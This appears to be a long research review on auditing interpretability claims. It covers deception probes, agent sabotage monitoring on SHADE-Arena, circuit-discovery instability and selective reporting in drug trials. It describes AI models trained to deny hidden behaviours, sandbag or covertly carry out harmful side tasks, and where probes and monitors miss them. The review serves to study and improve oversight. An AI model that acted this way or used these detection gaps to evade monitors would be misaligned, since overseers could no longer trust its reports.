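The easiest way to collect lies from a model is to instruct it to lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses transcripts in which a user asks whether a statement is true and a system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. This makes labels easy to produce and fairly clear. But every lie comes with an instruction to lie, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction.

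*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) works out how well. Suppose the model lies at a rate $d_h$ when told to be honest and $d_d$ when told to deceive, with equal numbers of each instruction. Something that only detects the instruction will then agree with the lie label at the rate

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-d_h) + d_d\right].$$

A probe that detects only which instruction the model received can score 95% accuracy as a lie detector if the model never lies under the honest instruction and lies 90% of the time under the dishonest one. In a control experiment, probes could tell the two instructions apart even on responses that didn't state an answer. The paper compares this problem to older doubts about probes and doesn't present it as new. Publishers can address it by reporting how often the model lied under each instruction and how the probe did on replies where the model disobeyed.

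A model that deceives on its own initiative has not been told to lie, so it has no such instruction to represent. It may also have a different reason to lie, such as hiding a failure, and nobody knows in advance which transcripts contain lies. AgentDecept therefore puts agents under pressure without telling them to lie, and uses Gemini 3.8 Flash to judge each run three times against a record of what the agent did. The resulting behaviour is closer to what a company would worry about, but the labels mark misleading reports, regardless of what the agent believed. Gemini 3.8 Flash also wrote some of the probes' training dialogues, so its mistakes could affect both training and testing.

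A bigger limitation is that the probe read a different model's activations, not the deceptive agent's. The researchers replayed Gemini's transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied the probe to that model. The probe may have learned to detect GLM's representation of a contradiction in the text. That would be useful for monitoring, but it isn't evidence about what goes on inside a deceptive model. The researchers call this experiment preliminary. Anyone who releases such a probe should say which model's activations it reads, who or what assigned the labels, and what definition they used.

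Labels can also be wrong. Cooney and colleagues checked a widely used test that pressures models to give wrong answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions. A model without the usual training to refuse disagreed with the answer treated as correct in 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. That model also makes mistakes, but if it was mostly right, even a perfect lie detector could appear to miss up to a third of the lies. A published sensitivity therefore needs an accompanying estimate of label error.

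### Lies that come from training

The main experiment in *Did you lie?* tests whether detectors that work on instructed lies also work on lies that a model learned in training. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models into 13 test models, each with a hidden behaviour that it denies. For example, one assumes that the user is a woman but says it has no information about the user's gender. The team looked for signs of this belief in the model's reasoning and in indirect tests, such as translating a sentence about going to the bakery into French, where the model used the feminine forms. Test models from earlier work often lacked such checks, so a probe may have failed on them because there was no lie to detect.

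The table gives median scores. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and the share of honest answers that the detector does not flag, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Apollo Research's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
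| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Apollo's probe still ranked lies above honest answers 75% of the time, but a balanced accuracy of 0.52 means it flagged lies only about four percentage points more often than honest answers. The team had set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary chat answers would exceed it, and that threshold was poorly suited to the new setting. A user with raw scores from both settings could see this, which the AUROC alone would not show, and perhaps choose a better threshold.

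When sensitivity is held constant, the same kind of failure appears as false alarms. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used a probe to decide which chat answers an expensive reviewer should check, with thresholds that caught up to 99% of lies. When the probe's training data came from a different dataset than the answers, its false-positive rate could rise to "impractical levels". A change in text format alone can also cause trouble. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which tests eight earlier probes on role-playing models, describes one that was trained on bare factual statements and could struggle with chats, so the researchers built a chat version. Publishers should report both error rates in at least one setting that differs from the training data, without changing the threshold.

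### Matching the probe to the deception

Perhaps researchers should stop looking for a general deception probe. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 linear probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B, each on only about 200 simple facts. The model received each fact under two prompts, such as "Pretend you are an honest person" and its deceptive counterpart, and the probe learned to tell which prompt the model had received. The team varied the prompts, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and none of the other choices explained more than 3%. These shares depend on the options the team tested, which included dozens of prompt pairs but only three layers. Still, the prompts' share was almost identical on Llama 3.3 70B, at 71.0%.

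A probe with the default prompts averaged an AUROC of 0.689 across ten test datasets. The best single replacement, chosen on held-out examples, raised the average by 0.032. Choosing a different probe for each dataset, from a set whose prompts described particular kinds of deception such as bluffing or concealment, raised it by 0.108. The largest gain was on a dataset where models are pressured to contradict facts they know. The default probe scored 0.374 on that dataset, worse than guessing, and a probe trained on dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

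The gain of 0.108 is probably too optimistic, because the researchers chose each best probe on the same data they used to score it. They acknowledge this and ran two checks. The probe that scored best on one half of a dataset also scored best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On artificial datasets, each built around one kind of deception, the matching probe beat the default in 12 of 16 cases but was among the three best in only 8. Matching therefore seems to help, but less reliably than the 0.108 gain suggests.

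Cooney and colleagues later trained Apollo's probe on these more varied prompts and found no overall benefit across 31 models, with median balanced accuracy falling from 0.84 to 0.81. Their test mixed many motives for lying, so this isn't much evidence against matching. But good prompts for one model can be bad for another, since balanced accuracy rose by 0.08 on Qwen 3.6 27B and fell by 0.13 on Qwen 3.5 27B. A publisher therefore needs to disclose the exact prompts, how many others they tried, and a separate score for every kind of deception and every model.

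### More data and larger probes

The most favourable results come from training on far more data. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) collects 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources and trains probes on 152,980 of them. In half the transcripts, the model states something that the context shows to be false. An automated check estimated that 0.74% of the labels were wrong. The probes read six layers of the model, and two of the four designs also combine information from many tokens.

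The main test ran agents on 14 scenarios from the SHADE-Arena benchmark. In half of the 700 episodes per agent, the agent had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. For example, the user wants to repay friends after a trip to Cabo, and the agent also schedules a payment of 5,000 for "resort fees". After each step, the researchers added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes".

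In these tests, AUROC understated the probe's big advantage over monitors that read the agent's actions as text. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest text monitor. When Qwen3.5-397B ran the agent, the best probe caught 73% of the steps from the start of the sabotage onwards, at a false-positive rate of 1% of steps. Across SHADE-Arena and a second benchmark, this probe design caught 25 to 28 percentage points more than a text monitor running on the large open model Kimi K3.

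The comparison has some limits. The text monitors didn't see the agents' reasoning, which often reveals sabotage. Some commercial models also refused to act as monitors on some steps. Claude Opus 5.5 declined 3,434 of 21,720 steps, while Kimi K3 declined none. The best probe design also varied by model. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, the simplest linear probes caught 45.6% of sabotage steps at the 1% rate, while the design that did best on Qwen caught 29.1%. Anyone who claims a probe beats other monitors should report what those monitors could see, how the comparison treated refusals, and the results of every design on every model.

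These rates are all per step. The Qwen episodes average about 31 steps, so a 1% false positive rate would raise a false alarm in about 27% of honest episodes if the alarms were independent, and in fewer if they cluster. Sensitivity per episode is probably higher than 73%, because a saboteur usually takes several steps and one alarm may be enough to catch it. The team set each threshold on the same honest steps it used for scoring, so the 1% rate may not hold on other data. The team also warns that false positives could be a problem in realistic use.

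The team documents its search for good settings unusually well. It tried 32 combinations of training settings for most designs and 16 for the simplest, and it reports the scores of the best combinations. All four of these used the highest learning rate tried, so a wider search would probably have found better settings, as the researchers point out. They also report results for two alternative follow-up questions, one of which raised the AUROC by up to 0.12 on the second benchmark. Other publishers could document their searches in the same way, ideally with more seeds, since the final probes all used the same one.

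The results of *Telling FIBS* and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* fit together fairly well, though they may seem to contradict each other. Probes trained on 200 facts under one pair of prompts are narrow. Broader and larger training sets help a lot, and on SHADE-Arena performance was still improving at 153,000 transcripts. This is a good reason to expect better general probes, but it isn't evidence that one will work in a setting where nobody has tested it. The agents in the main test were also still following instructions to misbehave.

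Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probe on seven of Cooney and colleagues' models with hidden behaviours and on one model of their own. It did much better than the earlier probes, with an AUROC above 0.90 on five of the eight models, but only 0.63 on a model that secretly underperforms at maths. They compared it with a simpler method, asking the model whether it had answered truthfully and measuring how strongly it leaned towards admitting a lie. This did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probe. Without that baseline, readers would probably attribute the probe's performance entirely to its access to activations.

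Their own test model steers enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and behaves normally with free users. When an enterprise customer asked about this goal, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-positive rate. When a free user asked, it caught 2%, no better than chance. The researchers suggest the model doesn't "believe" it has the goal when talking to free users. Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that lie detectors may similarly miss a model that believes its harmful conduct is right. An auditor who tested only as a free user would have found nothing, so a probe's documentation should list the roles and user types its maker tested, with the sensitivity for each.

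## Experiments on circuits: how method choices change the answer

Circuits are harder to check than probes. A labelled test set can expose a probe's mistakes, but nobody has a list of the connections a language model uses. Researchers have to intervene in the model and infer the circuit from what changes. There are many reasonable ways to intervene, so two competent teams can study the same behaviour in the same model and publish different circuits.

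### Activation patching and the choices behind it

Many of these experiments use a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. The usual metric $F$ for IOI is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

To score a component $k$ by activation patching, researchers also need an altered or corrupted prompt, such as the same sentence with three unrelated names. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, define the effect of giving $k$ its original activation during the corrupted run as

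$$\Delta_F(k) = F(\text{corrupted run with } k \text{ patched}) - F(\text{corrupted run}).$$

If the logit difference is 0.2 on the corrupted prompt and 1.4 after the patch, the patch has an effect of 1.2. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between components, so researchers often use gradients to estimate all the effects at once, a shortcut called edge attribution patching. They then average the effects over a set of prompts and keep the strongest edges as the circuit.

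Several choices along the way can alter the result:

- Corrupted prompt: swapping the two names asks the model a different question from replacing them with strangers.
- Ablation: besides the choice of stand-in value, researchers can replace a component's whole output or only what one edge carries.
- Metric: switching from logits to probabilities can change which components look most important.
- Threshold: a stricter cut-off gives a smaller circuit.
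- Prompt set: other sentences for the same task may favour other edges.

### Faithfulness scores that depend on the ablation

In 2024, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders compared seven well-known studies in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then rescored the IOI circuit from "Interpretability in the Wild", which had reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Ablating edges instead of whole components raised the median well above 100%, meaning that the logit difference in favor of the correct name was larger in the circuit than in the full model. Using values from other prompts instead of averages lowered the score, as did ablating at every token.

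The circuit's score also depended on whether logit differences were averaged across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1.5. Averaging first gives 2.25/2.5, or 90%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 150%, which average to 112.5%. Miller and colleagues also got a higher score by averaging percentages on the real circuit, where a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

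They also studied tiny models compiled from known programs, so that the correct circuit was supposedly known. In one of them, an edge carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Zeroing the edge destroys that information, so the edge belongs in the circuit, but replacing its value with one from another prompt changes nothing, so by that test the edge can be left out. An earlier study used one kind of ablation to search for the circuit and the other to define the correct answer, which made three automatic methods appear to fail on this model. With the same ablation for both, all three methods, adapted to work on edges, recovered the circuit perfectly.

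So two different circuits can both be right if they answer different questions. Publishers who name the ablation method tell readers which question their circuit answers. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) later found the same problem at the level of single neurons. Zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

### Circuits that change with the data

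Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treated a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and measured how much it varied. They used the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate sampling error. They drew 100 new datasets with replacement from each original dataset and searched for the circuit again each time. They compared circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

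Across three small models and three tasks, the bootstrapped circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.561. Two circuits of 100 edges each with that index share about 72 edges. Freshly generated datasets gave 0.790, so the bootstrap may overstate how much a circuit would change with new prompts. The bootstrapped circuits also gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of inputs on average, so some of the instability may come from circuits that were poor to begin with.

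A cleaner example comes from a task in which the model has to continue a sentence with a year later than the one already mentioned. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one set of method settings gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave one of 10, with nearly identical error rates of 19% and 20%. The two circuits shared only three edges, a Jaccard index of 0.086. A reader could not tell this from the error rates alone.

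Better methods can remove some of this variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces a method whose circuits are about as faithful as those from a popular older method and at least as stable under resampling. It also finds that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits, so pooling templates adds variation that a publisher could avoid. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers guarantees that a circuit will stay the same under limited changes to the example dataset.

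A circuit can be stable without being specific to its task. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole components are consistent from prompt to prompt, but they consist largely of the same MLP blocks across different tasks. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to their task but vary between prompts. A publisher who reports high overlap between runs should therefore also report the overlap with the circuit for an unrelated task.

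### Thousands of settings for one task

Most studies vary one or two choices. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven at once, using GPT-2 small and the IOI task. The choices were the discovery method, ablation, corrupted prompts, metric, threshold, prompt variant and seed. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan before running the main experiment. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file under the EU AI Act, giving the part of the model responsible for the task and how widely the work is spread.

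Two randomly picked combinations of the seven method choices gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) was that the behaviour is in the early layers, and the next most common (28%) was that it is in the late layers. Standardising the metric, the most influential choice, reduced the disagreement only to 59%. Changing the seed, which determined the sample of prompts, made almost no difference.

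These figures probably exaggerate how much careful analysts would disagree. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a third of them had only ten. Accuracy was as low as 51% for the smallest circuits, about the same as guessing between two names, and most researchers would discard such a circuit. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, disagreement fell to 27%. According to the paper's breakdown, pairs of ten-edge circuits account for about 87% of the remaining disagreement.

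Circuits with 5,000 edges or more always led to the same statement, but so did random sets of edges that large, so their agreement means little. Mid-sized circuits are more worrying, because those with 1,000 edges disagreed in 51% of pairs and those with 2,000 edges in 57%. Mahale doesn't report accuracy separately for these sizes, and a planned replication on a second model had not yet been completed. For now, the study is good evidence that settings can reverse a conclusion, but much weaker evidence of how often they would do so when chosen by competent researchers.

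### Several circuits for one behaviour

More data would reduce sampling error but wouldn't help if the model contains several circuits that fit equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations.

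In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found one circuit for IOI in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each got every IOI prompt right with the rest of the model's edges set to zero. They shared 96 edges, about twice as many as expected by chance. The team then found 20 good circuits, and one with only three edges, none of which was indispensable.

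Chen and colleagues conclude that the model normally runs many such mechanisms side by side, but their results leave room for doubt. With the first circuit's edges removed, the rest of the model got only 46% of prompts right, even though it still contained 93% of the second circuit. Either the few shared edges matter a great deal, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is switched off. A search over tens of thousands of edges might well find a set that can do the task but that the model doesn't normally use for it.

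Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the statistics of the input while keeping the task the same, and found circuits that looked different but carried out the same computation. Circuits with different edges may therefore still implement the same mechanism. Mahale tested this by checking whether the IOI circuits failed on the same prompts, and found almost no relation between their failures. But circuits that perform close to chance would fail on different prompts anyway, so this result doesn't settle whether the circuits share a mechanism.

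Faithfulness, as noted earlier, doesn't show whether removing a circuit removes the behaviour. A companion score called completeness does. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* defines it, in the notation used earlier for faithfulness, as

$$\text{Completeness}(C) = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $\overline{C}$ is the model with only the circuit ablated. Despite the name, the ideal value is 0, which means that without the circuit the model does no better than with everything ablated. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.9 and a completeness of 0.6 can do most of the job, but so can the rest of the model. Somebody who deleted it to disable a dangerous behaviour would be disappointed.

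### The subspace-patching illusion

Patching a single direction in a component's activations can change the model's answer through a pathway the model wasn't using, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). This can happen even though patching one direction seems more precise than patching the whole component.

A toy example with two numbers shows how. Suppose the first number is +1 for one answer and −1 for the other, but no later layer uses it. Later layers do use the second number, but it is 0 on every normal prompt. The model computes its answer elsewhere. The activations are then $(1, 0)$ on a prompt with the first answer and $(-1, 0)$ on a prompt with the second.

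Now patch along the diagonal direction $\mathbf{v} = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, taking the value from the first prompt and putting it into the second. The two activations differ by $\sqrt{2}$ along $\mathbf{v}$, so the patched activations are

$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\,\mathbf{v} = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The patch changes the second number from 0 to 1, which can change the answer. It combines a number the model doesn't use with a pathway that is usually inactive, making the direction appear to carry the feature and control the answer.

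Patching both numbers together gives $(1, 0)$, which leaves the answer unchanged. So a publisher who claims that a direction controls a behaviour should also report what happens when they swap the whole component. If swapping the component does nothing but patching the direction alone has a large effect, the direction is suspect. The check isn't conclusive, because another part of the component could cancel a real effect.

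### Two explanations of one network

Differences in method have already led two published papers to contradict each other. Both tried to explain how small networks perform group operations they have learned. A group operation combines two elements of a set into a third, as when two ways of shuffling a deck, done in turn, amount to another shuffle. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) described the network as turning each element into a matrix and multiplying the matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) instead described it as tracking which subsets of the group the elements belong to.

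Both papers passed peer review. Lan and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues, in a third paper in 2025, found each explanation partly correct but said differences in experimental method had prevented a direct comparison. These networks were tiny, and the operation they had learned was known exactly. A reviewer comparing two proposed circuits for deception in a large model would have neither advantage, and probably couldn't wait for a third paper to resolve the disagreement.

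Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers post replications, negative results and criticisms of published work, and gradually develop guidelines from what they learn. This could reveal such conflicts sooner. The platform would work much better if each paper came with runnable code for its tests, because a rival team could then apply those tests to its own explanation.

### Attribution graphs and their error nodes

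An attribution graph is a circuit for a single prompt, drawn between the latents of a dictionary. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one by replacing the model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. They keep the attention patterns fixed at the values they had on the prompt, which makes the effect of one latent on another a simple product. If latent $s$ has strength $a_s$ and its connection to latent $t$ has weight $w_{s\to t}$, the edge between them is

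$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}.$$

The edges into $t$ add up to its total input. The transcoder doesn't copy the MLP blocks perfectly, so the graph includes error nodes that make up the difference. An error node feeds into other nodes, but the graph doesn't show where its own value came from.

Two scores measure how much the errors matter, and a publisher should report both. Completeness (not the score of the same name above) is the share of the important nodes' input that comes from nodes other than errors. The replacement score is stricter. It is the share of influence from prompt to output that follows paths with no error nodes. A cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents, trained on an 18-layer model, averaged 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, so around 39% of the influence passed through at least one error node. Ordinary single-layer transcoders of the same total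 size had almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37.

The researchers prune the graph to make it readable, so the version people see explains even less. In one example, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87. The default pruning setting reduced it to 55 nodes with a completeness of 0.70, and a stricter setting reduced it to 27 nodes with a completeness of 0.58.

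Averages also hide prompts on which the method fails. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malware, disguised with scrambled letters, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Unusual text like this is common in attempts to get around a model's safeguards, so this gap is serious for safety work. Fixing the attention patterns causes another gap. When the model answered a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph showed that it had copied the letter from the right option but not how it knew which option was right.

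The latents can also mislead. In the team's comparison, the average path from prompt to output was 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with single-layer ones. Shorter paths are easier to read, but *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that a cross-layer transcoder can rewrite a multi-step computation as a sum of single steps and still match its output. The usual pressure for sparsity encourages this rewrite. The paper's evidence from real language models is preliminary.

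Using neurons instead of latents avoids error nodes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on a grammar task. Circuits built from the MLP blocks' outputs had to be about 100 times larger than those built from the neurons inside those blocks. Readers can therefore learn little from a circuit's size unless the publisher names the unit.

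Anthropic's researchers treat their graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing the original model. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph suggested that Haiku first computes "Texas" and then "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) replaced the Texas latents with California ones, and the model output "Sacramento". They had grouped and labelled the latents before measuring the effects of such changes, which makes the result more convincing.

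They also report that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. This unusually helpful disclosure suggests that a company showing one clear graph of a harmless decision has probably revealed little about the model's other decisions. A safety case that uses these graphs should state how many prompts were tried and how many produced a useful graph.

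### A shared benchmark with a private test set

Researchers can't compare circuits if each team scores its own differently. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is meant to fix this by providing four tasks, fixed corrupted prompts and two leaderboards. One leaderboard ranks methods for finding circuits, and the other ranks methods for locating a specific concept inside a model, such as the carried 1 in an addition. On the second leaderboard, sparse autoencoder latents did no better than ordinary neurons.

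Submitters can develop a method on public data, then send their circuits through an online service for final scoring on a private test set. For IOI, the private set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public training or test data. This makes it harder to tune a circuit to the test, but it doesn't show how many versions a team tried beforehand.

To avoid rewarding a lucky threshold, the benchmark asks for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges, one of the two main scores is

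$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk,$$

where lower is better. Small circuits hardly count in this score. Those with at most 10% of the edges make up a tenth of the range, and they are the only ones a person could hope to understand. So a good rank doesn't replace a faithfulness score for the circuit somebody actually publishes.

The results also depend on the ablation. On GPT-2 and IOI, edge attribution patching scored 0.03 when it searched with values from corrupted prompts and 0.28 when it searched with averages, where lower is better. Mueller and colleagues say this is expected, because the benchmark evaluates with corrupted prompts. When they tested the methods on a model trained to contain a known circuit, searching with averages was better at picking out the right edges, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.73 for corrupted prompts. The benchmark makes results comparable, but the method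 that scores best on it may not be the best at finding the true circuit.

### How far a causal finding generalises

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality Is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that the kind of evidence sets a limit on the conclusion. They use Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which separates associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a particular case. Take a model's refusals of harmful requests:

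- If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, refusal is readable there. The model may still not use that layer to decide.
- If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, that change affects refusal on the prompts tested. There may be other routes to refusal, and a new jailbreak may work differently.
- To explain why one particular jailbreak succeeded, researchers need to know what the model would have done with that same prompt if its activations had been different.

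Patching experiments mostly support conclusions of the second kind, but people making safety claims tend to go further and say that they have found the mechanism, or that disabling it will work against attacks nobody has tried. Joshi and colleagues, like Lin and Liu in their protocol for papers, want researchers to state the exact quantity they are estimating and which explanations their evidence can't tell apart.

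Lin and Liu also face the objection that engineers only need what works. The objection is reasonable for situations where somebody has tested the intervention. In other situations, engineers need a reason to expect the same result, and causal assumptions at least make that reason explicit. But the assumptions can be wrong. Where it's possible to collect new jailbreaks and test the intervention on them, most reviewers would probably learn more from that than from a longer list of assumptions.

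### Telling a stable circuit from a method-dependent one

How stable a circuit must be across methods depends on its use. If a company deletes a circuit to disable a behaviour, it may not matter that another method would have picked different edges, as long as the behaviour stays disabled on new prompts. But if the company claims that the model reaches its decisions through a particular harmless step, other methods must lead to the same interpretation.

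Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Mahale proposes testing the stability of the conclusion instead of the circuit's edges. The publisher lists the settings a competent analyst could defend, runs them all, and reports what share lead to the most common conclusion. This test is closer to what a safety case needs, but only if the publisher first excludes circuits that can't do the task, using an accuracy threshold fixed in advance, because otherwise the result mostly reflects those circuits.

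| Disclosure | Sign of a stable circuit | Sign that it depends on the method |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap across resampled prompts, at a fixed size | High, and much lower for an unrelated task | Low, or equally high for any task |
| Faithfulness under at least two ablations | Similar, or different for a reason the publisher gives | Good under only one |
| Conclusion under other defensible settings | Nearly always the same | Changes with the metric or threshold |
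| Completeness on new prompts | Behaviour disappears without the circuit | Rest of the model can still do it |
| A second search that penalises shared edges | Finds nothing as good | Finds an equally good circuit elsewhere |
| Results for each prompt, including failures | Most prompts close to the average | Very high and very low scores cancel out |

The publisher must also provide the code, the corrupted prompts and any settings that failed to run. One of the seven discovery methods in Mahale's experiment crashed every time on its own library's standard task. Without a report of that failure, another team could have spent days discovering it.

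## What studies of selective reporting found

Outsiders rarely have a list of everything the makers of interpretability tools tried, so it is unclear how often the makers leave out their worse results. Medicine has such lists for some drug trials, and some psychology journals agree to publish a study before anyone knows its results. Research in both fields suggests how much selective reporting can distort the published evidence.

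Chan (2008), in *Bias, Spin, and Misreporting*, traces selective reporting to two decisions researchers make after seeing their data: whether to publish a study, and which analyses and results to report. The first leads to publication bias, where published studies look more favourable than the full set of studies. The second can lead to outcome switching, where researchers plan to judge a treatment by one measurement and then report another.

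### Trial protocols and published reports

Before a clinical trial starts, the researchers write a protocol that names its outcomes. The primary outcome is the main measurement, such as survival after a year. In 2004, Chan and colleagues compared protocols with the reports that followed. Of 82 trials, 51 (62%) changed, omitted or introduced at least one primary outcome, according to *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports*. A second study by Chan's team that year looked at government-funded trials, whose funders had no drug to sell. But 42 of 48 trials still left out at least one measure of whether the treatment worked, and 16 of 26 left out at least one measure of harm.

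These comparisons show that outcomes changed but not why. Researchers can have good reasons, such as finding that a measurement doesn't work. In a 2013 study of surgical trials covered by the same review, 75 of 152 trials had discrepancies, but the discrepancies favoured statistically significant results (ones that chance alone would rarely produce) in only 21 of the 75. Studies of which outcomes researchers report in full give better evidence of bias. *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias* covers four, all of which found that significant outcomes had 2.2 to 4.7 times the odds of being fully reported. At those ratios, researchers who fully report half of their non-significant outcomes would fully report 69% to 82% of their significant ones.

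### Antidepressants in the regulator's files

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials. The FDA also receives the protocols in advance, so the company can't hide a failed trial from the agency or switch its outcome. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues used these files to check the published evidence on 12 antidepressants. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the check for four newer antidepressants. The effect sizes below are the average advantage over a placebo, in standard deviations.

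| | Older drugs | Newer drugs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Patients | 12,564 | 13,747 |
| Successful trials that journals reported accurately | Nearly all | 15 of 15 |
| Other trials that journals reported accurately | 4 of 37 | 7 of 15 |
| Effect size in the FDA files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The older antidepressants did work better than a placebo, but the results published in journals overstated their advantage by about a third. The results of 23 of the 74 older trials remained unpublished. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that the unpublished share ranged from none for fluoxetine (Prozac) to 67% for bupropion.

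All eight of the badly reported trials of newer drugs concerned vilazodone or desvenlafaxine. Journals published vilazodone's two successful trials but not its five unsuccessful ones. Its effect size was 0.28 in the journals and 0.16 in the FDA files. One unsuccessful trial of desvenlafaxine went unpublished, and two other unsuccessful trials appeared only in a combined paper. That paper departed from the original plan for handling patients who dropped out, and it highlighted a significant result.

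The vilazodone case is like a maker training sixty dictionaries and publishing four. Even if both published trials were completely accurate, a doctor who read only those would overestimate the drug.

Reporting seems to have improved between the older and newer drugs. By then, leading journals had begun to require researchers to enter their planned outcomes in a public registry before a trial starts, and a 2007 US law had made registration compulsory for many trials. Turner and colleagues think these rules probably helped, but lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might be enough to explain the improvement. The size of the remaining problem is also uncertain, because when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the effect size for the newer drugs was 0.33 in both sources. The study covers a single class of drugs and leaves out side effects.

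### Switched outcomes and the journals' replies

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tried to correct outcome switching as it happened. For six weeks in late 2015, they checked every trial published in five leading medical journals against its protocol or, if they couldn't get one, its registry entry. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, the reporting guideline for trials. CONSORT allows changes to outcomes if researchers declare them in the report, so the team counted declared changes as correct.

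Of the 67 trials, 58 had undeclared discrepancies. The trials correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes each. The team sent a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

The *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*) and *JAMA* rejected every letter. *NEJM* replied that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT" and that it lacked the space to report every outcome. It suggested that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, a comparison that took the team one to seven hours per trial. *The Lancet* published 16 of 20 letters, after an average of 150 days. The *BMJ* published all its letters online and formally corrected one trial.

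Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that a plan made in advance is "not an altar at which to worship". Plans can be bad, but that doesn't explain why a report should conceal a change to one. The editors also cautioned readers against relying on COMPare's assessments, after which none of the trials' authors responded to the specific complaints. Authors did reply in *The Lancet*, but most misunderstood what correct reporting requires. In another case, an *Annals* paper listed its protocol as available on request, but the drug company refused to share it because it was confidential.

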